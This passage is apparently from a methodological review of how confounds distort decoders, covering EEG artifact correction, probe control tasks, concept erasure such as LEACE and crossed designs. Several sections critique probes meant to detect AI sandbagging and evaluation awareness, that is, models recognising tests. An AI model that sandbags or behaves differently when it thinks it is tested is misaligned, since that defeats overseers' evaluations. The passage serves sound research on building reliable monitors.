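A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network was slightly more accurate, but it could have reached much of that accuracy by memorising words. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 and 31.4 points).

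Later papers questioned the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is too unlike real language because it gives a word like "love" only one tag, although "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read from a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

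High selectivity doesn't rule out a confound, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says it indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target. A probe for test prompts might detect only layout and still be right 95% of the time. If each prompt gets a random label instead, layout doesn't help, and accuracy on new prompts falls to 50%. The probe's selectivity is therefore 45 points. A probe that detected the intended concept with the same accuracy would have the same selectivity.

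In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) report a decoder that distinguished imagined speech from rest with 61% accuracy in people it had not been trained on. When they repeated the whole analysis 200 times with shuffled labels, accuracy averaged 50% and never reached 61%. They then applied the decoder to the two seconds before the imagery, when participants were taking in the prompt and preparing to articulate it. It labelled this interval as imagery just as often as it did the imagery itself. The shuffled-label test ruled out chance and a fault in the procedure as explanations for the accuracy, but it could not show that the decoder had merely detected the state of someone who has just received a prompt.

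Random labels would be more useful for probes if researchers assigned them to whole groups of texts, such as all those from one template or source, as Li and colleagues did with blocks. If a probe trained on these labels can predict them on the test texts, the split allows leakage.

### Untrained networks and unrelated models

Another control keeps the real labels but replaces the model with a copy whose weights are random. This copy has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a probe on the trained model should have to outperform one on an untrained copy, because a probe can beat guessing by using structure that was already in the input.

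Untrained models can score well above chance. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for interpretable features gave scores of 0.60 to 0.68 in untrained copies of three language models and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained ones. The paper attributes the untrained scores to similarities between the vectors that represent the input tokens, which survive random processing.

Probes can also score almost the same on trained and untrained networks. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which studied a network that designs molecules, probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, so training had clearly taught it something that the probes didn't detect.

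A model that lacks the behaviour being studied can also serve as a negative control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe on a model with 70 billion parameters to predict which prompts would derail its answers. The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.866 and beat a shuffled-label baseline at nearly every layer. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a much smaller model that never gave derailed answers. The derailing prompts were more ambiguous, and the small model represented that ambiguity. The probe's higher accuracy on the large model may reflect that model's own behaviour or a more detailed representation of the same prompts.

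The main limit of untrained networks as controls for confounds is that training improves a model's representation of many things, including layout, style and ambiguity. A probe that does better on a trained network than on an untrained one decodes something that training made easier to read, which could still be the confound.

### A lie detector that recognised the author

Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, combined a stricter comparison with a negative control. They studied sandbagging detectors that read embeddings (vectors summarising a finished text) rather than the activations of the model that wrote the text. The detector caught 89% of the sandbagging when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when all the texts came from the same model.

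This drop alone could mean that sandbagging is harder to spot within one model's writing. In the negative control, the researchers compared honest texts from two different models. The probes still separated them with high accuracy, although none of the texts were deceptive. That result alone would show only that a text reveals which model wrote it, not that the detector relied on this. Together, the two results are strong evidence that the detector had learned to recognise the author. A probe on activations could fail in the same way if its honest and deceptive texts came from different models or data sets.

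## Regressing out or erasing the confound

Researchers who suspect that a detector relies on who wrote a text, or that a decoder relies on blinks, can try to subtract the confound's influence from the signals and retrain. Subtraction can also remove part of the target, as cutting words from a text can, but the loss is harder to notice.

### Splitting a recording into sources

Independent component analysis (ICA), which McDermott and colleagues used to separate brain activity from artifacts, treats each electrode's signal as a weighted sum of sources. Suppose a brain signal s and an eye signal e reach two electrodes, the first of them closer to the eyes:

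x₁ = s + 3e

x₂ = s + e

Anyone who knew these weights could recover the sources by algebra, as e = (x₁ − x₂)/2 and s = (3x₂ − x₁)/2, but ICA has to estimate the weights from the recording alone. It searches for combinations of electrodes whose time courses are as statistically independent as possible. A researcher or a program then picks out the components that are artifacts, such as one that is strongest near the eyes and jumps with every blink. Setting that component to zero and adding the others back together gives x₁ = x₂ = s.

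The separation is rarely this clean. If the estimated eye component is really e + 0.2s, deleting it leaves only 0.4s at the first electrode and 0.8s at the second. Such errors are especially worrying when eye movements and brain activity both vary with the task, because this violates the method's assumption that the two sources are independent.

Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2024), in *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, measured how artifact correction affects decoders. They took recordings of 40 people in seven standard experiments and processed them in 2,592 ways, varying the filters, the reference electrode and several kinds of artifact correction. Correction lowered accuracy in most experiments. EEGNet performed well above average on data with no preprocessing.

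Accuracy dropped most in experiments where one would expect artifacts to vary with the task. Removing eye components reduced accuracy most when the decoder had to tell which side of the screen a target was on, a task in which people may glance towards the target without meaning to. Removing muscle components reduced it most when the decoder had to tell which hand pressed a button. Kessler and colleagues conclude that the decoders had used the artifacts, and that uncorrected data can give higher accuracy but less valid results.

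That is the most likely explanation for the eyes. The button presses are less clear. Hand muscles are too far from the electrodes to be picked up, so the deleted components may have come from neck or face muscles that tensed differently for each hand. But the motor cortex also behaves differently for each hand, and if some of its activity ended up in the components labelled as muscle, deleting them would lower accuracy in the same way. Accuracy can also drop for reasons unrelated to either signal. One correction method discards bad trials, and when slow drifts were still in the data, it apparently discarded so many that the decoder had too few left to learn from.

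A negative control gives some independent support for correction. With some processing choices, decoders appeared to succeed before the stimulus or response, when there should have been nothing to decode. Kessler and colleagues found that artifact correction made these false successes rarer in most experiments, although filters that smear a signal backwards in time probably also contributed to them.

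Software can also split a language model's activations into components, but researchers couldn't tell which ones to delete without a catalogue of the patterns that confounds produce. Regression is easier to carry over to language models because it needs only a measurement of the confound.

### Subtracting what the confound predicts

Residualization starts from a measured confound N, such as the length of a prompt. For each component hⱼ of the signals, the researcher fits a regression

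hⱼ = cⱼ + βⱼN + error

then subtracts cⱼ + βⱼN and trains the decoder on what is left. If the confound is simply present or absent, βⱼ is the difference between the component's average with it and without it, so the subtraction gives both groups the same average. The method extends to several confounds at once. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, researchers removed the influence of eight properties of the stimuli, including average brightness, from every magnetic sensor at every moment.

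The trouble is that the regression credits the confound with any effect of the target that accompanies it. In the earlier model of activations, h = aT + bN + noise, only bN ought to go. But texts with the confound usually have the target too, so the regression coefficient is b + (2ρ − 1)a. Apart from a constant, what remains is

a(T − (2ρ − 1)N) + noise

The table shows how well a score along a then detects the target, with the same noise as before.

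| Share of texts in which confound and target match (ρ) | AUROC before | AUROC after residualization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

In the earlier example at ρ = 0.9, removing the confound lowers the mixed probe's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.67, even though the activations contain a clean target signal that gives 0.92 on its own. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of how much the probe used the confound. An AUROC that stays above 0.5 is still evidence of a target signal, because it would have fallen to 0.5 if the activations had contained only the confound.

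The new score still depends on the confound, but in the opposite direction. Before residualization, adding the confound to a text raised the mixed score 0.8 times as much as adding the target did. Now it lowers the score by 0.8 times as much as the target raises it.

### Fitting the regression inside the training fold

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found another way residualization can fail. They decoded sex from brain scans of 217 people, with brain size as the confound. Brain size alone predicted sex with a score of about 0.8, where chance is 0.5. When they regressed brain size out of the whole data set before cross-validation, performance often fell significantly below chance.

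To see why, consider an extreme case in which the confound matches the label perfectly, with ten positive and ten negative examples. After the regression, each class averages exactly zero in every component. If two positive examples are held out for testing and the remaining eight average 0.1 in some component, the two test examples must average −0.4, because the ten sum to zero. Whatever the decoder learns from chance differences in the training set is therefore reversed in the test set. With many components, the reversals add up. In a simulation with 1,000 components, a perfectly correlated confound and no real signal, the decoder got every test example wrong.

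The remedy is to estimate the regression on only the training examples in each fold, then apply those coefficients to the test examples. Accuracy on simulated data without a signal then returned to chance. On the brain scans, performance was lower than without any correction but still above chance.

Snoek and colleagues suspect this bias contributed to a disagreement between two published studies. The earlier study decoded which rule people were following, but the effect disappeared in many brain areas once the researchers regressed out reaction time across the whole data set. The later study controlled for reaction time differently and found widespread decoding.

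Dropping cases until the confound and the label were no longer correlated biased the results upwards. Snoek and colleagues discarded 100 of the 217 people to balance brain size in one type of scan, and the decoder did as well as before or better with far fewer examples. The discarded people were disproportionately hard to classify. In a simulated data set chosen because it showed the effect most strongly, the decoder misclassified 75% of the discarded cases and 20% of the others, and dropping those cases raised accuracy from 59% to 80%.

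### Three kinds of reasoning from three data sets

A perfect match between confound and label also occurs in research on language models. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, represents three kinds of reasoning differently. They used 250 tasks of each kind:

| Reasoning | Data set | Task | Answer options |
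|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | Apply rules to a passage | 4 |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | Answer a science question | 4 |
| Abductive | αNLI | Choose the best explanation of two observations | 2 |

A linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. Sahoo and colleagues then regressed out each task's source data set, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that the original separation was "entirely driven by format confounds".

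The result cannot support that conclusion. All the deductive tasks came from LogiQA, all the inductive ones from ARC and all the abductive ones from αNLI, so the data set variable is identical to the label. Regressing it out gives the three classes almost exactly the same average activations (the regression's penalty accounts for the small difference), which leaves a linear probe nothing to learn. This case corresponds to the last row of the table for the model of activations, where ρ = 1. Accuracy would have fallen to chance, or below it with a regression on the whole data set, even if the three data sets had used identical layouts and the model had represented each kind of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the data set may also remove genuine signal. They suggest removing only option count and response length, but leave this for later work. Option count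 has a similar problem, because only the abductive tasks have two options.

One supporting figure also looks wrong. Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of options reached 33.3% accuracy. But two options always mean an abductive task, so it can get all 250 of those right. If it labels every task with four options deductive, it gets another 250 right, or 500 out of 750 (66.7%). Option count is therefore a much stronger confound than the paper reports. It still can't explain the whole result, because the probe was almost perfect on the two data sets with four options.

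Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of each kind of reasoning. The intended description was the closest match in 42.5% of cases. They take this to mean that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. But with several hundred tasks, 42.5% is well above the 33.3% expected by chance, so either the reasoning or the subject matter differed somewhat.

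They also added a steering vector, computed from two kinds of reasoning, while the model retried up to 15 tasks it had previously got wrong. The model solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. The reported p-value of 0.286 corresponds to five random directions doing at least as well as the steering vector, since (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. This is weak evidence that the steering vector has no effect. On 15 tasks, the difference is little more than one task. The lowest possible p-value with 20 random directions is 1/21, or 0.048, so the steering vector would have had to beat all of them to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

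The paper's warning still holds despite these objections. When each label comes from its own data set, a probe's perfect accuracy is not evidence that the model distinguishes kinds of reasoning or that it fails to, and no analysis of these 750 tasks could show which is true.

### Prompt length and code that works

Residualization is more informative when the confound varies separately from the label. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on 444 programming tasks to predict whether a model's first attempt would pass the tests, using activations from just before the model began to write. Prompt length was a plausible confound because it predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657 by itself. Di Cicco regressed it out of every component, refitting the regression on each training set, and the probe's AUROC fell only from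 0.881 to 0.842.

Non-linear classifiers given only the length scored at most 0.657, so length in any form is unlikely to account for the probe's 0.842. But the tasks ranged from easy to hard and the regression removed only length, so the probe could still be detecting how difficult the problem is rather than anything specific to the code the model is about to write.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), removing length had a larger effect. Probes for specious research methods had an average AUROC of 0.92 on subject areas they had not been trained on. This fell to 0.79 after researchers removed the direction in the activations that tracked length. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.94 in one subject area and 0.49 in another, because the templates differed in length. The probes detected more than length, but the drop of 0.13 could mean either that they relied partly on length or that removing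 the direction also removed some information about the target concept.

### Linear concept erasure

Residualization requires a measurement of the confound for every text, including each new one. Least-squares concept erasure, the method introduced in *LEACE* (2023), needs labels for the confound only while it is being fitted. The result is a fixed formula that applies to any activations x:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

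Here μ is the average activation vector. The matrix W rescales the centred activations so that they have the same variance in every direction. P then picks out the part that correlates with the confound, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling so that this part can be subtracted from x.

LEACE makes the average activations the same for every class of a label, while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. Equal averages are provably necessary and sufficient to prevent every linear classifier from predicting the label better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss.

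How much erasing a concept raises a model's prediction error depends on what else the erasure method removes. *LEACE* erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B. This raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so using that method alone would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

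The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. A linear probe for the confound will score at chance on those data by construction, so that score is not evidence that the erasure will work on new texts.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when target and confound are correlated, even with unlimited data, an eraser like LEACE must either destroy the linear signal for the target or leave the confound linearly detectable among cases with the same target label. The score T − 0.8N in the example above shows the second outcome. Its average is the same with and without the confound, as LEACE requires, but among texts with the target, it is lower when the confound is present.

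A test on 19,237 chest X-rays confirmed this. The target was a collapsed lung, and the confound was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis.

To protect patients' privacy, He, Li and colleagues propose estimating the confound's effect separately within each target class and erasing only that effect. The method also suits probes. In the model of activations, the confound's effect among texts with the same target label is b alone. Removing it leaves aT + noise, and the AUROC for the target returns to 0.92 at any ρ below 1. At ρ = 1, as in the data from Sahoo and colleagues, the confound never varies within a class, so its effect can't be estimated there.

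A confound can also leave a non-linear trace, such as shifts in opposite directions that cancel in the average. LEACE then changes nothing, but a neural network could still detect the confound. A linear probe on the same activations couldn't exploit such a trace, so LEACE's guarantee is strong enough for judging that probe. The guarantee is too weak for claims about what the model can use, because the model's later layers are not linear.

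*LEACE* conjectures that hiding a concept from every non-linear decoder is intractable in general without destroying other information. Newer methods come close in particular cases. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of non-linear classifier predicted gender from erased representations of short biographies only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points better than a constant guess. On another data set, one of the three was still about 7 points better than a constant guess. Such tests can't rule out that an untested classifier would recover the concept.

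### The confound has to be measured well

Regression and erasure remove only what the confound's label captures. Suppose the activations in the earlier model contain the confound but not the target, and ρ is 0.9. A probe for the target then has an AUROC of 0.84, only because of the confound. Regressing out the confound should reduce this to 0.5. But if the confound's label is wrong in a random 10% of texts, the AUROC falls only to 0.64. This is close to the 0.67 that remained when the activations did contain the target and the labels were perfect, so a researcher could easily mistake one case for the other.

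Prompt length is easy to measure without error, but writing style is not. If the source of a text is used as a proxy for style, regressing out or erasing source also removes everything else that differs between sources, which may include the target concept. Any confound that nobody has identified stays in the data.

To remove authorship from a sandbagging detector, for instance, a researcher would need to know which model wrote each text and have both honest and sandbagged texts from every model. With that data, the researcher could also skip the regression and test the detector on each model's texts separately.

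## Experiments that vary concept and confound separately

A collection with honest and sandbagged texts from every model would be a crossed design, which contains every combination of target and confound. If the target and the confound can each be present or absent, there are four combinations, or cells. If the cells are equally large, the confound does not predict the label in the training data. A researcher can also test an existing decoder on the four cells by checking whether its score changes with the target, the confound or both.

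A counterfactual edit creates a missing combination of concept and confound from an existing text by changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone. If the edit works as intended, even confounds nobody has thought of stay the same. A crossed collection of unrelated texts balances only the confounds the researcher chose to cross.

In the earlier model of activations, a regression on both target and confound can separate their effects in existing texts, but only if the two differ in some of them. If they match in 90% of texts, the regression needs about 2.8 times as many texts as a balanced crossed design for the same precision, because the target's variance at a fixed value of the confound is 0.09 instead of 0.25. The regression also assumes that the two effects add. A crossed design can test this assumption by comparing the target's effect with and without the confound.

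### Recordings from paralysed volunteers

People cannot reliably relax every muscle of the head on request, so a group in Adelaide used a drug to completely paralyse six healthy volunteers, all staff or colleagues, for about an hour while they were artificially ventilated. *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* (Pope, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group recorded the volunteers' EEG during the same tasks before and during paralysis.

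Most of the scalp signal above about 20 cycles per second disappeared along with the muscle activity. Between 50 and 100 cycles per second, muscle power was 5 to 200 times greater than brain power over much of the scalp. Only the top of the head and the lower frequencies were relatively free of muscle activity.

These recordings also show how well correction works, because they provide a muscle-free signal for comparison. The two best cleaning methods, one of them independent component analysis, raised the highest usable frequency from about 20 to about 40 cycles per second over much of the central scalp. No method matched the muscle-free recording across the whole scalp. Also estimating the current flowing out of the scalp at each point nearly eliminated contamination in the centre, but not close to the muscles.

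*Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008) shows that muscle contamination also varies with the task. In 98 people with working muscles, power between 30 and 100 cycles per second rose during mental tasks. This power did not depend on task difficulty, but it was higher in tasks that involved moving the limbs or eyes. In four paralysed people, the tasks produced no significant change.

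This is close to a crossed design, with rest or a task as one factor and working or paralysed muscles as the other. It is good evidence that muscles cause most of the rise. But four people are too few to rule out a small response from the brain, and the comparison is between different people.

Paralysis may also affect brain activity. Pope and colleagues found that the alpha rhythm at the back of the head differed slightly between the two states. They suggest that the volunteers were more alert while waiting for the drug and more relaxed once it had taken full effect.

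### Separating the eyes from the task

Most BCI researchers can't paralyse their participants to control for movement, but they can change the task. In *Global cortical activity predicts shape of hand during grasping*, five people reached for a drink can, a CD, a credit card, a coin or a screwdriver. The researchers put every object in the same place so that participants' eyes would probably move the same way each time. A decoder identified the object 40% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

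Using one location removed the most obvious eye-movement confound, but the objects still looked different. The decoder often mistook the coin for the CD, which the researchers attribute to similar hand movements. But a coin and a CD are also both flat discs, so a decoder of visual responses might make the same mistake. Separating the two explanations would require participants to grasp one object in several ways and several objects in the same way.

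Treder and Blankertz (2010), in *(C)overt attention and visual speller design in an ERP-based brain-computer interface*, separated attention from gaze. In their spelling system, symbols briefly grow larger one after another, and the decoder looks for the brain's response to the user's chosen symbol. Users normally look directly at it. Thirteen people used the system both this way and while staring at a dot in the centre of the screen. An eye tracker stopped the trial if their gaze strayed.

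The system still worked without eye movements, but much less well. When users looked at the symbol, the decoder relied mainly on early visual responses, and when they looked at the dot, it relied on later responses linked to attention. The task was also harder when users looked at the dot, and they made more mistakes counting how often their symbol grew. The drop in performance therefore doesn't measure how much the ordinary decoder depends on gaze.

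The way a task is set up can also create a confound. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to identify handwritten letters from EEG. In one early experiment, people wrote the characters of "HELLO, WORLD!" in a row of boxes while looking at the tablet. The reported accuracy was 94% with ten classes, but Ravishankar and colleagues reached 85.6% with a single component that tracked horizontal eye movement.

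That result shows only that eye movements would have been enough. A second test gives better evidence that the decoder used position. The letter L occurs in both words, so Ravishankar and colleagues trained a decoder with Ls from the first word only and tested it on the L in the second. Although the hand movement was the same, the decoder did no better than chance.

They found other problems in later experiments. In one, people watched the letter appear on a screen as they traced it, so their eyes probably followed the pen. In another, people began writing as soon as the letter appeared, so the recordings mixed the brain's response to seeing the letter with its control of the hand. The decoder in that experiment reached about 45% accuracy on 26 letters, but five electrodes prone to eye and shoulder artifacts reached 24% by themselves. Chance was 3.8%. Two further experiments recorded each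 letter in its own block. In at least one of them, the decoder tended to confuse neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, rather than letters with similar shapes, as one would expect if it had learned when each letter was recorded.

Ravishankar and colleagues argue that preprocessing can't fix such data, because classifiers will almost always detect whatever remains of the confound. They don't test this claim directly, but the recordings from paralysed volunteers support it for high-frequency muscle activity.

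Their own experiment presented four letters in mixed order. Each letter disappeared about half a second before the signal to write, and participants looked at a cross on the monitor instead of at their hand. The best decoder averaged 41.3% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. But writing different letters moves the arm and shoulder differently, and no crossed design can separate a letter from the movements that form it. With imagined writing, which avoids those movements, accuracy fell to 28.8%, one of the four participants was not above chance, and decoders did not work on sessions outside their training data.

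### Balance within the training set

A crossed design can still mislead a decoder if the training sets are unbalanced. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, give an example with two conditions, A and B, and four recording runs. The signal depends only on the order of the trials:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (signal 10) | A | A | B | B |
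| Second trial (signal 20) | B | B | A | A |

Both conditions average 15, so the design as a whole is balanced. But suppose the researcher trains a decoder on runs 2 to 4 and tests it on run 1. In the training runs, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3, so the decoder learns to label high signals as A. In run 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so both predictions are wrong. The same happens whichever run is left out, so accuracy is 0%. Holding out one run of each order at a time solves the problem, because both conditions then average 15 in the training set.

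Görgen and colleagues point out that an ordinary control analysis would miss this. If reaction times followed trial order in the same way, a t-test would find no difference between A and B. They recommend applying the same decoder and cross-validation to the suspected confound.

For probes, the remedy is to split each of the four cells between training and test sets in the same proportion. With hundreds of texts per cell, a random split usually keeps the proportions close enough. Imbalance is more likely when the researcher keeps all texts from a topic or source in the same set, since one large source can skew the proportions.

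### Ordinary requests that look like tests

Devbunova used a crossed design to study test awareness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, to separate benchmark questions from casual user requests, and a second on all four combinations of context and layout. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that the probes classified as tests, using activations from layer 24.

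| Prompts | Source | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark layout | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual form | First lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Requests in casual form | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests in benchmark layout | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

MMLU, ARC and GSM8K are standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic. MuTual tests reasoning about conversations, and ShareGPT is a collection of real chats. To fill the last cell, another model, DeepSeek-V3, turned suitable requests into multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

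Devbunova also ruled out length and formality as explanations. Benchmark questions originally had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for casual requests, so Devbunova selected requests whose lengths matched. When the requests were rewritten in a formal, academic tone with the same layout, the first probe still classified about 0% of them as tests, so it was not detecting formality. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites had accidentally included answers. When Devbunova removed these, the share classified as tests rose from 55–70% to 94–95%.

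The first probe flagged 0% of the requests in their original layout and 94.5% after the layout changed, which is strong evidence that layout drives the probe. It is less clear whether the probe was wrong. The label "deployment" records where a request came from, but the model sees only the text. Someone who receives an everyday request as a question with four lettered options has good reason to suspect a test, so changing the layout also changed the evidence about whether this was a test. A probe that perfectly tracked the model's estimate of whether it was being tested might also have flagged most of these prompts.

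### What the second probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the context once layout no longer revealed it. But both deployment cells came from ShareGPT and neither test cell did. The probe was trained on 80% of the pooled data and evaluated on the other 20%, so it could have succeeded by recognising the sources. It could also have used DeepSeek's style, because DeepSeek rewrote only deployment prompts. And unless the split kept both versions of each request together, the probe could have been trained on the casual version and evaluated on the rewritten one.

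The MuTual result makes this explanation more plausible. The second probe classified every MuTual prompt as a test, although the first line of a conversation rarely indicates that it is one. A probe could more likely recognise the style of MuTual dialogues. These prompts were also shorter than the others, because Devbunova matched lengths only between the two cells used to train the first probe.

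A linear probe could also have succeeded with meaningless labels. There are three ways to divide four cells into two pairs: by context, by layout, or diagonally, with benchmark tests paired with casual requests. As with the arbitrary labels for 20 topics, a linear probe can usually learn any of the three. Training a probe on the diagonal division would be a useful negative control, like the arbitrary block labels that Li and colleagues used for EEG. If that probe were as accurate as the second probe, the fall from 94.5% to 7.2% would be little evidence that the second probe had learned context.

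Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave Devbunova's prompts to a range of models and asked them directly. The best model scored an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491, no better than guessing. Either the activations contain information about the context that doesn't show up in the model's answers, or the second probe relied on something other than the context.

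Nayan and colleagues favour hidden knowledge as the explanation, based on an experiment with other prompts. Rewording those prompts lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 57.5% to 33.8%, while probes trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The probes therefore still work when prompts are paraphrased, but they could still be decoding a confound, because a reworded prompt can keep its topic and other features of its class.

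A better test would hold out whole sources. Researchers could train the second probe on MMLU, ARC and one set of casual tests, then test it on GSM8K, a different set of casual tests and requests from a different chat collection. They could also avoid using separate sources. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts, each with the same task framed once as a test and once as a user's request, and tested the probe on four other data sets. The pairs match in topic, length and style, so those confounds are unlikely. However, some of the test versions mention a benchmark or test, so the probe may respond to those words rather than to the situation they describe.

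### Editing one attribute at a time

Klein used edits to measure how much a probe's score depends on a confound, in four settings:

| Texts | Target | Confound | Edits judged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 210 | 41% |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Negation ("not", "never") | 1,427 | 58% |
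| Product reviews | Negative opinion | First person ("I", "my") | 1,083 | 68% |

People wrote the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. Two language-model judges then compared each edited text with its original, in random order and without being told which was which or what should have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that the target had stayed the same, the text was no less fluent, and its meaning had not changed in any other important way. Both also had to find that the confound had changed, except in the product reviews, where a word list was used to check this.

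The probes read activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the tokens of each text. Klein used three standard methods, including logistic regression and the difference of means, with various settings at seven layers. This gave 70 probes for each model and setting. In their training texts, the confound matched the target 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Klein then calculated

sensitivity = (average change in score when only the confound changes) / (average difference in score between the target classes)

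A sensitivity of 0 means that the edits have no average effect, and 1 means that changing the confound moves the score as far as changing the target class would. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much the scores moved when neither the target nor the confound changed. The median effect of the placebo edits was only 0.01 to 0.06. Comparing the human edits with the placebos is less reliable for restaurant reviews, because the human edits changed more of the text.

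When the concept and confound matched in 90% of training examples, the best probe for restaurant service on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.966, and nine other probes were statistically equivalent to it within a margin of 0.01. Their sensitivity to food ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. At the upper end, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved its "service" score most of the way to the other class. On Gemma, the equivalent probes' sensitivity to food ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. Equally accurate probes for occupation on Qwen ranged from 0.09 to 0.42 in their sensitivity to gender.

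A researcher could not have used AUROC to identify the better probes. Among the competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity to the confound ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings and models. Checking that a probe responds to the target didn't help either. The best probes for restaurant service all responded strongly to edits that changed the service, with effects of 0.84 to 1.19, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

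In ordinary product reviews, negation is more common in negative reviews than in positive ones (64% and 30%), while first-person words are about equally common in both (66% and 68%). When Klein chose training texts so that each attribute matched the target 90% of the time, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. A correlation in the training data was therefore enough to make the probe depend on first-person words, even though they are unrelated to sentiment in ordinary reviews.

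### Balancing, erasing and selecting

Klein's results let us directly compare preventing a confound with correcting for it. The table shows sensitivities for logistic regression on Qwen, with the layer and penalty chosen by AUROC on separate development texts. The erased probes use a method related to LEACE that works within each target class.

| Confound | 90% match | 90% match, confound erased | 50% match |
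|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the food | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Gender | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| First person | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Negation | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

Erasure helped everywhere, and on biographies it lowered sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07 with no meaningful loss of AUROC. Balanced training did better than erasure except on negation, where there was little to correct. Erasure may have done worse because it has few informative texts. When the confound matches the target in 90% of 2,000 training texts, the two differ in only about 200.

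Image models show a similar gap. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compared training a probe on edited examples with projecting the unwanted direction out of the activations. Training on edited examples scored 84.7 and 70.6 on the paper's measure of improvement for two data sets, while projection scored 53.4 and 22.6. The paper attributes the gap to the model spreading a concept over several directions, so removing one leaves the others.

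Probes trained on balanced data can still give unreliable scores for individual texts. For restaurant reviews on Qwen, the best balanced probes had a median sensitivity of 0.07, but the median absolute change in score was 0.25, because increases in some scores nearly cancelled decreases in others. A monitor that judges one text at a time would still make errors because of the confound.

Researchers who can't balance their training data can at least choose among probes more carefully. Klein picked the probe with the highest AUROC on the development texts where target and confound disagreed, instead of on all of them. On Qwen, this lowered average sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 for food, from 0.22 to 0.13 for gender and from 0.17 to 0.11 for first person. AUROC on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.012. When the candidates included erased probes, Klein always picked one of those by this method,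 and the three sensitivities fell to 0.34, 0.03 and 0.07.

The method requires labels for the confound but no edits. It should not be the only criterion, because on texts where the target and the confound always disagree, a score that only detects the absence of the confound ranks the target perfectly.

### When an edit changes more than intended

Crossed designs carry over well from brains to language models, and editing texts makes them more powerful. When a researcher edits a text and reruns the model, nothing else changes, so any real difference in the activations must come from the edit. A person, by contrast, may remember a display or be more tired the second time they see it. However, paralysis stops all muscle activity at once, including any that nobody suspected as a confound. No comparable method would remove layout, vocabulary and style from a text while keeping its meaning. Klein's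 results therefore apply only to the confounds chosen for editing.

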